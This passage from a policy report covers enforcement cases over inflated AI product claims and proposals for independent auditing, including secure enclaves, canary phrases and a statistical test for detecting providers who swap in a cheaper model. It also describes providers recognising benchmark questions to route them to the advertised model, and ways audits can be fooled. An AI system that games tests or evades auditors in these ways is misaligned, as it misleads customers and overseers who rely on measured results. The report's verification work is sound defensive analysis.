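| Nate's shopping app | Over 90% automated | Effectively 0% automated | Criminal and civil cases against the founder |
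| Pieces' medical summaries | Under 1 severe error in 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate" | Agreement to explain or audit the figures |

### A detector tested on the wrong text

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. According to the complaint in FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and had put it online with their test results. Workado advertised the students' 98.3% score on academic text. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and Workado had run no tests of its own on such text.

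The students had tested the model on other writing, where its best accuracy was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and many readers will know the case by that number. But accuracy also counts the human texts that a detector correctly clears. If the students used equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures come from the same test, then

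74.5 = (53.2 + *x*)/2,

where *x* is the percentage of human texts it cleared. This gives 95.8%. A detector that catches about half of AI texts and wrongly flags 4% of human ones is much better than the coin toss to which the FTC compared it, since a coin would flag half of both. The advertised 98.3% is still far too high, but the fair comparison is with 74.5%.

The FTC could establish this without forcing the release of any secret test results, because the students had published theirs. Anyone who knew which model Workado used could have found them.

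The final order, from August 2025, bans Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that this evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and that Workado must describe it online within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, and the FTC announced no fine. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each breach of an order.

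### What internal records can reveal

Investigators usually need more evidence than this. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that requires documents, written answers or testimony and that a court can enforce. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has similar powers. Investigators can then compare a published figure with the company's own definition of it, the logs behind it, and what staff wrote about it at the time.

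Records matter most when a claim concerns how a product works and not just its results. Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that Presto had told investors the system eliminated human order-taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, but workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

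A customer at the drive-through couldn't have detected the workers abroad, because the system read the order back in a computer-generated voice. Presto's rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. That figure helps a restaurant decide how many people it needs at the window, but it is badly misleading for an investor, because Presto had to pay those workers abroad. Presto later disclosed that even by this definition, its own technology averaged 85% and only certain restaurants had reached 95%.

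The SEC quoted internal messages showing that executives knew about the problem, including a January 2023 warning that investors didn't know that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC didn't disclose whether it had compelled Presto to provide these messages or Presto had volunteered them. Presto corrected its public statements between October and December 2023, after learning of the investigation, so investors benefited from the investigation more than a year before the SEC's order. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC took the company's poor finances into account and imposed no fine.

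The case against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, suggests how a vendor could defeat an investor's own checks. Nate's app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases at any online shop. The SEC's complaint (SEC, 2025) alleges that Saniger told one investor that the app was more than 90% automated. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the true rate at effectively zero in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. It alleges that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand while Saniger raised more than $40 million.

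Investors asked questions, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and gave false reasons for the secrecy, such as that the data was a trade secret. The SEC also alleges that he told engineers to stand by during demonstrations to complete test purchases (Holland & Knight, 2025). An investor who ordered shoes could confirm that they arrived, but not whether software or a person had filled in the form. The dashboard could have shown this, provided Nate hadn't altered it.

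These remain allegations. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and neither the criminal case nor the SEC's parallel civil case had reached trial when Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reviewed them in June 2026. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for 5 November. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve Saniger in Spain. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, calls this the first case over AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of settling. A trial would let the defence challenge the government's measurements, which rarely happens in a settlement.

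Founders of other companies have gone to prison. The former head of Kubient, an advertising-technology company, was sentenced to a year and a day after pleading guilty in a related criminal case. Kubient had told investors that its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, but according to the SEC it had analysed no actual data. *AI Startup CEO Gets 1-Year Sentence For $40M Fraud* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the founder of a supposed AI business-automation company received one year. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Artificial Intelligence Stays in the SEC's Cross Hairs* (2025) lists an SEC case about a start-up chief's false statements about a humanoid robot.

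### An error rate too low to check cheaply

State attorneys general can bring cases under consumer laws that are much older than generative AI. Texas did so against Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced the settlement in September. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. The state called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" but didn't publish a measured rate.

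Confirming such a low rate would take a great deal of work. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. If a clinician needed five minutes to check each summary against the patient's record, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work.

Refuting the claim could take much less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 summaries would have only a 3% chance of containing any severe errors. Finding two would be almost conclusive evidence against the claim. Checking the sample would take 250 hours, which a state investigating software used by at least four hospitals could reasonably pay for. Without such a check, the settlement is evidence that Texas doubted the figure, but it doesn't establish that the figure was wrong.

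Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate, according to Healthcare Dive, and said the agreement was not a financial settlement. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosure may tell a hospital what the company counts as "severe", but only an audit checks the number. The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind it on request after one year.

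### The 2026 inquiry into AI laboratories

The largest AI companies have begun to face similar scrutiny. CBS News reported the FTC's inquiry on 30 September 2026 in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October, the FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The inquiry mainly concerns safety and potential harm to consumers, not how much work the products save, and it has produced no public findings.

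Still, it could test some of the companies' claims. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a blog's summary of Curi's article, says the demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered marketing materials, incidents and safeguards. Investigators could compare what a company told customers about a safeguard with what its engineers had recorded. The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, according to the same blog's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR has tested models under non-disclosure agreements, which generally don't excuse anyone from answering a subpoena. But the public may never see what the agency collects, because investigators usually keep it confidential unless they bring a case.

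### Why most exaggerations escape

Legal action is slow. Workado's advertisements had appeared by November 2022, and the final order came 33 months later, after the company had dropped the 98% claim. The order against Presto came more than three years after its first misleading statement. Saniger's alleged false statements began in 2019, six years before the charges. An AI product can go through several versions in that time, so a ruling seldom helps anyone choosing between current products.

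The agencies also have limited staff. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year End Update* (2026) notes a significant reduction in the SEC's workforce in 2025. When cases are rare, penalties must be large to deter companies. If an exaggeration earns a company $500,000 and regulators catch one in 20, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make exaggerating unprofitable on average. In the SEC's first two cases over exaggerated claims about using AI, in 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but prosecutors need evidence of deliberate fraud.

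All four companies in the table were small compared with the leading AI developers. Small companies may exaggerate more, or they may make cruder claims and have fewer lawyers to check them first. These cases don't show which explanation is right, because regulators don't investigate a random sample of vendors. The absence of a case against a large vendor is not evidence that its figures are sound.

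Courts generally treat vague praise, known as puffery, as opinion that no reasonable buyer would rely on. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model in the world might well count as puffery, but its claim that the model scored 99.9% on a named test is objective. "Transforms the way your team works" is legally safer for a vendor than "saves 40% of staff time", though it gives the buyer less information.

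None of the four cases concerned time saved. The closest example comes from the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own body for disputes about US advertisements. In 2025 it recommended that Microsoft drop or qualify a productivity claim for Copilot, because the supporting study showed only that users felt more productive. The British civil servants' figure of 26 minutes a day has the same weakness. The division can't fine anyone, but it handles the kind of claim that regulators have mostly not pursued.

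### Would heavier penalties make vendors publish less?

Vendors can object that penalties punish the most open companies. A company that publishes an error rate gives regulators something to disprove, while a rival that promises "trusted, accurate AI" risks very little. If penalties were heavier, a cautious lawyer might advise deleting the number, and honest vendors might be the first to stop publishing. Companies might also share less with outside testers if regulators can demand the testers' files. Buyers would then have fewer claims to check.

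There is little direct evidence on whether AI vendors would react this way, but they would have an incentive to, and it would be strongest if the law punished every figure that turned out to be wrong. For instance, a large automatic fine over OpenAI's early score for o3 would have discouraged other companies from publishing results before release, even though a clear label saying which version OpenAI had tested could have prevented much of the confusion.

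The duty to have evidence is much less likely to silence honest vendors, because they can meet it by testing before they advertise and keeping the results. Workado could have lawfully advertised "98.3% on research abstracts, 74.5% on other text". Regulators can keep the heaviest penalties for companies that invent results or hide what they know, and set lighter ones for those that publish their method and correct mistakes promptly. But a vendor can avoid the duty by making no measurable claim, and advertising law gives a buyer no right to demand one.

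## What a standing system of independent verification would need

Outsiders check vendors' claims irregularly. A buyer runs a trial, a university team happens to study one product, or a regulator opens a case years after the advertisements appeared. Food, aircraft and company accounts, by contrast, are checked on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A similar system for AI products would need competent testers with access to the product and its records, test cases the vendor hasn't seen, and a way to pay testers that doesn't reward favorable results. It would also have to publish bad results and put an expiry date on every finding. Some of these parts exist, but mostly to check safety rather than how much work a product saves.

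### Accredited testers

Accreditation is an official check on the organization that does the testing. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and act impartially. A national body inspects the laboratory and lists the tests the laboratory is competent to perform, so accreditation for testing batteries does not cover testing chatbots. The standard could cover AI products, but inspectors need an agreed test method to inspect against, and most claims about time saved have no such method.

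Buyers are more likely to come across a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company earns one by showing that it has suitable procedures for tasks such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, has been checking the firms that issue these certificates, starting with a group of seven. Neither UKAS nor the certifiers measure what the product does, so a vendor could hold a valid certificate and still advertise an inflated figure.

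The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, but judged both premature because standards are still developing and a certificate might imply agreement that doesn't exist. The government decided to start with the people who do audits. In June 2026 it backed a new consortium, which has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills auditors need and list the information they need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The roadmap leaves out certification of AI products. The National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement, which techUK's *One year on* mentions, may be more useful for checking performance claims.

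### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for regular audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It covers safety and security claims by developers of the most advanced AI, such as a claim that a model can't help with a cyberattack. It also touches on capability claims, because one of its risk categories includes unreliable performance, but it doesn't cover whether a product saves time. Several contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI and would gain from more auditing.

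The plan grades audits by assurance level, which indicates how much the conclusion rests on the audited company's own word. The cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | What auditors do | What they still take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months and read some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some internal tests, interviewing staff and confirming that customers get the tested model | That the parts they sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
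| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Add tamper-evident hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

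Presto's drive-through system shows the difference between levels 1 and 2. A level 1 auditor might have placed some orders, heard a computer-generated voice and accepted the company's definition of an intervention. A level 2 auditor who read the logs and interviewed staff would probably have found the workers abroad. If prosecutors are right that Nate's founder hid the automation rate from investors, even a level 2 audit of Nate might have failed, because level 2 auditors assume that the company isn't deceiving anyone.

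Current practice reaches level 1 at best, because developers choose whether to admit outsiders, usually give them only a few weeks, and often let them do little more than send questions and read the answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced AI and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones.

They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Auditors at those levels must be confident that nobody has left out anything important, even though an employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Auditors also need to see a company's most valuable secrets without giving thieves a new way to get them, and to keep watching after the first inspection. The paper suggested that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

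A productivity claim rarely justifies that expense. Levels 1 and 2 carry over. The one large change is that the auditor has to work mainly at customers' sites, because a vendor's records can show how many tickets its agent closed but not how long the customer's staff spent correcting the agent's work.

The plan's eight recommendations carry over unevenly:

| Recommendation | Use for productivity claims |
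|---|---|
| Fund public analysis of how many audits exist and how good they are | Applies unchanged |
| Create a body with government backing to audit the auditors | Applies, and the body could repeat a sample of trials |
| Accredit auditors | Applies, but they need skills in workplace experiments |
| Give good-faith testers legal protection | Applies, and should override bans on publishing benchmarks |
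| Settle whether existing insurance policies cover harm from AI | Matters less, because a disappointing product seldom injures anyone |
| Require audits in government purchasing | Applies, and would give vendors a reason to make measurable claims |
| Fund research to make levels 3 and 4 practical | Useful mainly for confidential testing |
| Try out levels 3 and 4 at leading companies | Unnecessary |

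The legal protection in the fourth row is called a safe harbour. Without it, a researcher who breaks a vendor's terms of service to test a product can lose their account or face a lawsuit. An audit firm may also decline the riskiest work, because its report could damage the share price of a far larger company. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse what they find. They also warn against protecting auditors so broadly that nobody is liable when an audited product causes harm. Vendors could offer much of this protection now by promising in their terms not to punish honest testing.

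### Keeping both sides' secrets

Vendors want to keep their models private, and testers want the same for their questions. For NIST's face recognition tests, developers give NIST a working copy of their model, which resolves the conflict in the tester's favour. When a tester instead sends questions to a vendor's servers, the vendor can read them. The contract can forbid the vendor to keep the questions or train on them, and the tester can add distinctive made-up phrases, called canaries. If a later model can reproduce a canary, the vendor has probably broken the contract. These measures are inexpensive and work today, but they detect a leak only after it has happened.

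Secure hardware can protect both sides at once. It relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works in four steps:

1. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software, a short code that would change if the software did.
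2. The vendor and the tester check the signature. The vendor then sends its model and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases the score, together with a signed record of the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test program.
4. Customers later use the model inside another enclave, which confirms that its fingerprint matches the one in the record.

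A standing system of independent verification would need to hide the test questions from the vendor and the model from the tester, while still letting the customer know which model earned the score. It would also need to prevent anyone from secretly typing the answers.

The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The same model cost $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At these prices, the prototype cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's summary gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio between the two set-ups without an enclave.

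Even at 48 times the price, a small test is affordable. Running 500 tickets of 1,000 tokens each would cost $29 instead of 60 cents, although it would take about three days instead of 41 minutes. Model size is a bigger obstacle. The researchers used a small model and still had to compress it to fit. Compression lowered its score on a knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so a vendor could fairly object that the test covered a worse product. Newer graphics chips have enclaves of their own, and the researchers expected these to cut the extra cost to about five times. But the largest models need many chips working together, which the enclaves of the time did not support. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken part in a trial on such chips, but only with small systems that no customer used.

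Both sides also have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several makers' enclaves. Repeating the test on a second maker's hardware makes a false score less likely. It also makes a leak more likely, because breaking either enclave would expose the model and the questions.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The vendor first publishes a fingerprint of its model, then runs the test on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. In this basic form, the vendor still sees the questions, so the tester can't use them again. The proofs also take far more computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower, and Brundage and colleagues say the technique needs more research before anyone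 can use it at scale.

An enclave or a proof can establish that a particular model earned a particular score, but it can't make the test a good one. A signed score on 500 easy tickets would still mislead a buyer whose tickets are hard.

### Checking that customers get the tested model

Most customers use AI outside enclaves, so a provider could pass a test with one model and then serve another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that providers have a motive to do this because a smaller or compressed model needs less computing and the customer sees only text. A provider might also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only during tests.

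*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a way to detect substitution from the text alone. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a token with a low probability is surprising. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates, for each reply from the provider,

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²,

where *s* is how surprising each token is, *H* is how surprising the model's own choices would be on average at that point, *σ*² is the variance of that surprise, and the sums run over all the tokens in the reply. If the advertised model wrote the reply, *z* is usually near zero. Another model will sometimes choose words that the advertised one would almost never use, which makes *z* large.

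Honest providers also change the text, for instance by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Such changes tend to shift every reply's score in the same direction. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the provider if there are more of these than honest set-ups produce.

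A check takes 200 requests, a few minutes of computing and less than 16 cents in fees. Among 26 services that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method never detected it at that share of replies.

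A flag should lead to a second check before anyone accuses the provider. At the highest false-alarm rate, an honest service that faced an independent check every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.931¹²).

The method also requires a copy of the advertised model. Anyone can download the two models in this study, but not Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Their developers would have to let an auditor run the check on the developers' premises. Other outsiders can only repeat the same questions and watch for a lasting change in the answers.

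### Who pays the tester

An auditor that depends on a vendor for future contracts has a reason to please it. This is the hardest problem for a standing system, because the vendor is usually the only party willing to pay for a test of its product.

Financial auditors have the same conflict. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The United States then created a board to inspect auditors and restricted the consulting they could sell to the companies they audit. But companies still pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues note that the board's inspectors keep finding box-ticking audits that risk missing serious problems.

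Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because the companies being rated pay some agencies and investors pay others. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by both kinds of agency. The two ratings differed more when the agency paid by the company seemed to have more business to lose, as one would expect if the fees affected its judgment.

Product-safety testing suggests that sellers can pay for independent verification under the right conditions. Manufacturers pay UL, an American testing organisation whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year. UL tests against published standards, other bodies check its competence, and regulators can test products from the shops and order recalls. If a laboratory certifies a dangerous toaster, a fire can also reveal the mistake. There is no such visible failure when an AI product saves 10% of staff time instead of 40%, so someone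 has to go back and measure the savings.

The Gujarat experiment tested a remedy for inaccurate pollution audits. Under the old system, 29% of readings wrongly showed that a plant met the legal limit. The rules already barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who cheated risked losing their licence. But plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably hadn't taken them.

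For half of the 473 plants, the researchers chose auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another agency re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring better people doesn't fully explain the improvement. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

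Inspectors can deter cheating by re-checking only some reports. If they re-check one in five, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeating the measurements is also the best answer to the objection that audits turn into box-ticking, because inspectors who read only the paperwork reward tidiness rather than accuracy. Productivity claims suit this approach because later customers can show within months whether an audited figure was about right, whereas an error in a safety audit may not show up until a rare disaster years later.

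Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and a fund run by a regulator or industry body, but don't choose one because there is little evidence on how well each works. In other industries, auditors often treat 10% or 15% of their income as the most they can safely take from one client. That limit is hard to apply when only a few companies build the most advanced AI, since even an auditor with six equal clients would get 17% of its income from each.

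A levy on sales would also reduce the burden on small vendors. A vendor with annual sales of $1 million can't pay $300,000 for a level 1 audit, but a levy of 0.5% would cost it $5,000. In a market with annual sales of $1 billion, the levy would raise $5 million a year. Large vendors would object to paying for tests of their competitors, and whoever ran the fund would face lobbying over which products to test first.

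In the 1890s, American fire insurers supported the laboratory that became UL because they had to pay for fire damage. Today the AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. As with the policies on model performance, the insurer has a reason to be strict because it has to pay claims. But most policies pay for harm, so insurers have little reason to find out whether an agent saves 40% of staff time or 10%.

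### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has made part of this law. From 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly independent audits of developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The 2028 start gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

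Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

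These rules are weaker than the Gujarat reform. The developer still chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. The Act requires auditors to be competent but doesn't set up accreditation or provide for anyone to repeat part of their work. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue.

The audit also checks only whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which mostly concern catastrophic risks such as help with making weapons. One requirement is that the developer follow its own published safety framework, so a company that promises little may find it easier to pass. The Act doesn't cover claims about time saved, but its rules on access, signatures and publication could serve as a model for a law that does.

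### Publishing failures and setting expiry dates

A vendor that can hide bad results can repeat a trial until it gets a good one, much as companies could withdraw unwanted scores from Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, a public register should list every trial before it starts and later show its result or the reason it stopped. The vendor should be able to read the draft report and correct factual errors, and any remaining objections should be printed beside the result. It shouldn't be able to withdraw after seeing its score.

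Vendors can reasonably object that their next release will make any audit out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while a level 2 audit takes months. Brundage and colleagues would therefore tie each finding to specific conditions, such as the model version and settings, and automatically withdraw the finding when an important condition changes. They would examine things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the running service.

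For a productivity claim, a full trial once a year and a short test after each major update would be a reasonable compromise. The short test can use held-back cases, as in customers' own testing. If the old version solved 72% of 200 sealed tickets, the new one can be tested on another 200. This could easily miss a fall of less than about 9 percentage points, but it would catch an update that broke the product.

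### One claim from start to finish

The support agent in the invented sales line, "saves 40% of staff time", is an example of how the parts would fit together. Suppose a government department will consider only agents with a registered claim. The vendor therefore registers the claim that, in online shops, version 4.2 reduces paid staff time per ticket by at least 40% on average. The vendor sells $30 million of the product a year and pays a 0.5% levy, or $150,000, into a central fund.

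The fund's managers choose an accredited laboratory at random and pay it a fixed fee. The laboratory picks 12 shops at random from the vendor's new customers, so the vendor can't choose its most satisfied ones. It also records how many shops refuse. In each shop, a random 10% of tickets go to staff working without the agent. Before the trial, the laboratory publishes its definitions and calculations. The calculations include the time staff spend checking the agent and dealing with customers who come back.

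The agent runs on another company's model, so neither the vendor nor the laboratory has a copy of the model to compare the replies with. Instead, the laboratory asks the agent the same 50 questions every day to see whether the answers change. It also gives the agent 200 sealed tickets from shops outside the trial and keeps another 200 for later.

After two months, staff have spent an average of 34% less time per ticket with the agent, and the savings in individual shops have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 12 shops, the 95% confidence interval is

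34 ± 2.20 × 8/√12, or 29% to 39%.

The 2.20 replaces the usual 1.96 because the sample is small. The claim of 40% fails. The vendor objects that two shops, which saved only 24% each, had given the agent outdated help articles. Without those two shops, the average would be 36%. The laboratory prints the objection but keeps 34% as its result, because its plan didn't exclude badly prepared shops and future customers will include some.

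The register publishes the result within 30 days. A second laboratory has already repeated the measurements in two of the shops, chosen at random and without warning, and its figures agree. Four months later, the vendor releases version 4.3. It solves about as many of the held-back tickets as version 4.2 did of the first set. The finding stays on the register until it is a year old, with a note that the laboratory measured staff time only for version 4.2.

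A buyer still doesn't know what its own saving will be. If shops' savings follow a normal distribution, the range for one new shop is

34 ± 2.20 × 8 × √(1 + 1/12), or 16% to 52%.

A shop that would lose money on a saving of 16% should run its own trial before it cuts any staff. The vendor can truthfully advertise an average saving of 34%. If it keeps advertising 40%, a regulator can find the contrary evidence on the public register without demanding internal documents.
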